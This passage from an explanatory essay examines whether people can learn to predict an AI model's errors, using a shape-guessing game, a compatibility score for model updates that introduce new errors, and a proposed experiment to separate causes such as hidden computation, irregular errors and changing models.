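One player first noticed that Marvin failed on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and eventually worked out that it failed on all small circles. Players in general scored better when one combination of features, such as "red and square", covered all the errors than when it took two. They scored worse when the shapes had more visible features.

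Irregular errors hurt players' performance most. Players still improved with practice when Marvin failed on 70% or 85% of the shapes that fitted the rule and never on others. When it failed on 85% of the shapes that fitted the rule and 15% of the rest, the share of players making the best choice stayed near 50%.

The payments may partly explain that last result. Accepting pays only if Marvin is right more than 80% of the time. With errors on 15% of the other shapes, a player who knows the rule perfectly gains an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent per accepted shape, compared with 4 cents when those shapes are safe. Players therefore had less to gain from learning the rule. Each condition also had only 25 players, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude careless ones, which makes the errors look easier to learn than they were.

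Vision models are probably closer to the hard condition. The animal classifier that PRIME examined was often right inside its failure modes, and it was almost certainly wrong at times outside them. A photograph also has far more features than a coloured shape, and the ones that matter may have no name. The game shows that opacity alone doesn't prevent people from anticipating errors, but it gives no reason to expect them to learn a real network's errors as easily.

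### How an update undoes what users have learned

An update can make a user's knowledge of a model's error boundary out of date. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, the same researchers, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), imagine a doctor who has found over a year that a program's advice on elderly patients is reliable. The developer then replaces the program with a version that is 98% accurate instead of 95%, but the new version errs on elderly patients.

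They measure the damage with a compatibility score:

C = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version gets right)

Suppose an old model is right on 800 of 1,000 pictures and a user knows exactly which ones to doubt. The new model corrects 100 of the old errors but makes 50 new ones, so it is right on 850. It is still right on 750 of the original 800, so C is 750/800, or 0.94. If the user keeps doubting the same pictures as before, they accept the 50 new errors and reject the 100 corrected answers. At the game's rates, the user's earnings fall from $32 to $22, although the model's accuracy has risen by five percentage points.

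The game produced the same effect with real players. Halfway through 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Players did better when the update only removed errors, but when it also introduced new ones, they did worse than players whose Marvin never improved, because they had to relearn the boundary.

Ordinary retraining often brings new errors. Gagan Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on 200 examples and then on 5,000, using records of reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital. Compatibility, the share of the old classifier's right answers that the new one also got right, ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. At the lowest score, a classifier predicting hospital deaths lost 60% of its predecessor's right answers while AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.77. Accuracy did not necessarily rise too. If the old version was right on more than 62.5% of cases, this loss would make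 the new one less accurate even if it corrected every old error.

Developers can reduce the problem by adding a term to the training penalty:

total penalty = ordinary penalty + λ × (penalty on cases the old version got right)

A larger λ penalizes new errors more heavily. In these tests, developers could gain some compatibility with almost no loss of performance, but high compatibility could reduce performance. *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, published the same year, reports the same trade-off across the three collections.

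None of these data were images. Different networks make similar errors, which suggests that many old errors would remain after an update, but DASH's pictures misled some models far more often than others. Opacity makes updates harder to cope with because nobody can tell what has changed by inspecting the model. Even so, a developer can run the old and new versions on the same labelled pictures and publish the kinds of picture on which only the new version fails.

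### Telling the obstacles apart

The evidence is uneven across the four possible obstacles, which are hidden computation, irregular errors, too little practice and changing models. The apartment experiments are the best test of hidden computation because they varied only whether people could see the model's workings. People who could see them were worse at catching mistakes. However, these experiments involved no pictures. *HIVE* tested pictures but did not compare an open model with the same model when its workings were hidden.

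The shape game isolated the effect of irregularity and the update experiment isolated the effect of change, but both used artificial errors. Practice helped people with the VQA model but not with the foxes, and either too little practice or irregular errors could explain the difference. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared how different patterns of error affect people.

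A single experiment with a concept bottleneck model could test all four. Participants would predict whether the model would be right on new pictures, without seeing its label. Only half would see the concept values, so the computation would be open to some and hidden from others while the model's errors stayed the same. Other groups would work with a second model that is equally accurate but whose errors follow simpler rules. Everyone would practise on several hundred pictures, and halfway through, some would get an updated model without being told.

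| Main obstacle | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Hidden computation | People who see the concept values foresee more errors after equal practice |
| Irregular errors | People foresee more errors with the second model, while practice and concept values add little |
| Too little practice | Forecasts keep improving long after the first 50 pictures |
| Changing models | Forecasts get worse after the update and recover with new practice |

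The researchers should also train a failure predictor on thousands of the model's past outputs. If it can predict errors that people still can't after seeing hundreds of pictures, the errors have a pattern that people can't find or can't put into words, and showing people the right concepts might help. If the predictor fails too, there may be no pattern, and a clearer view of the computation would probably help only by letting people check each answer as it comes.
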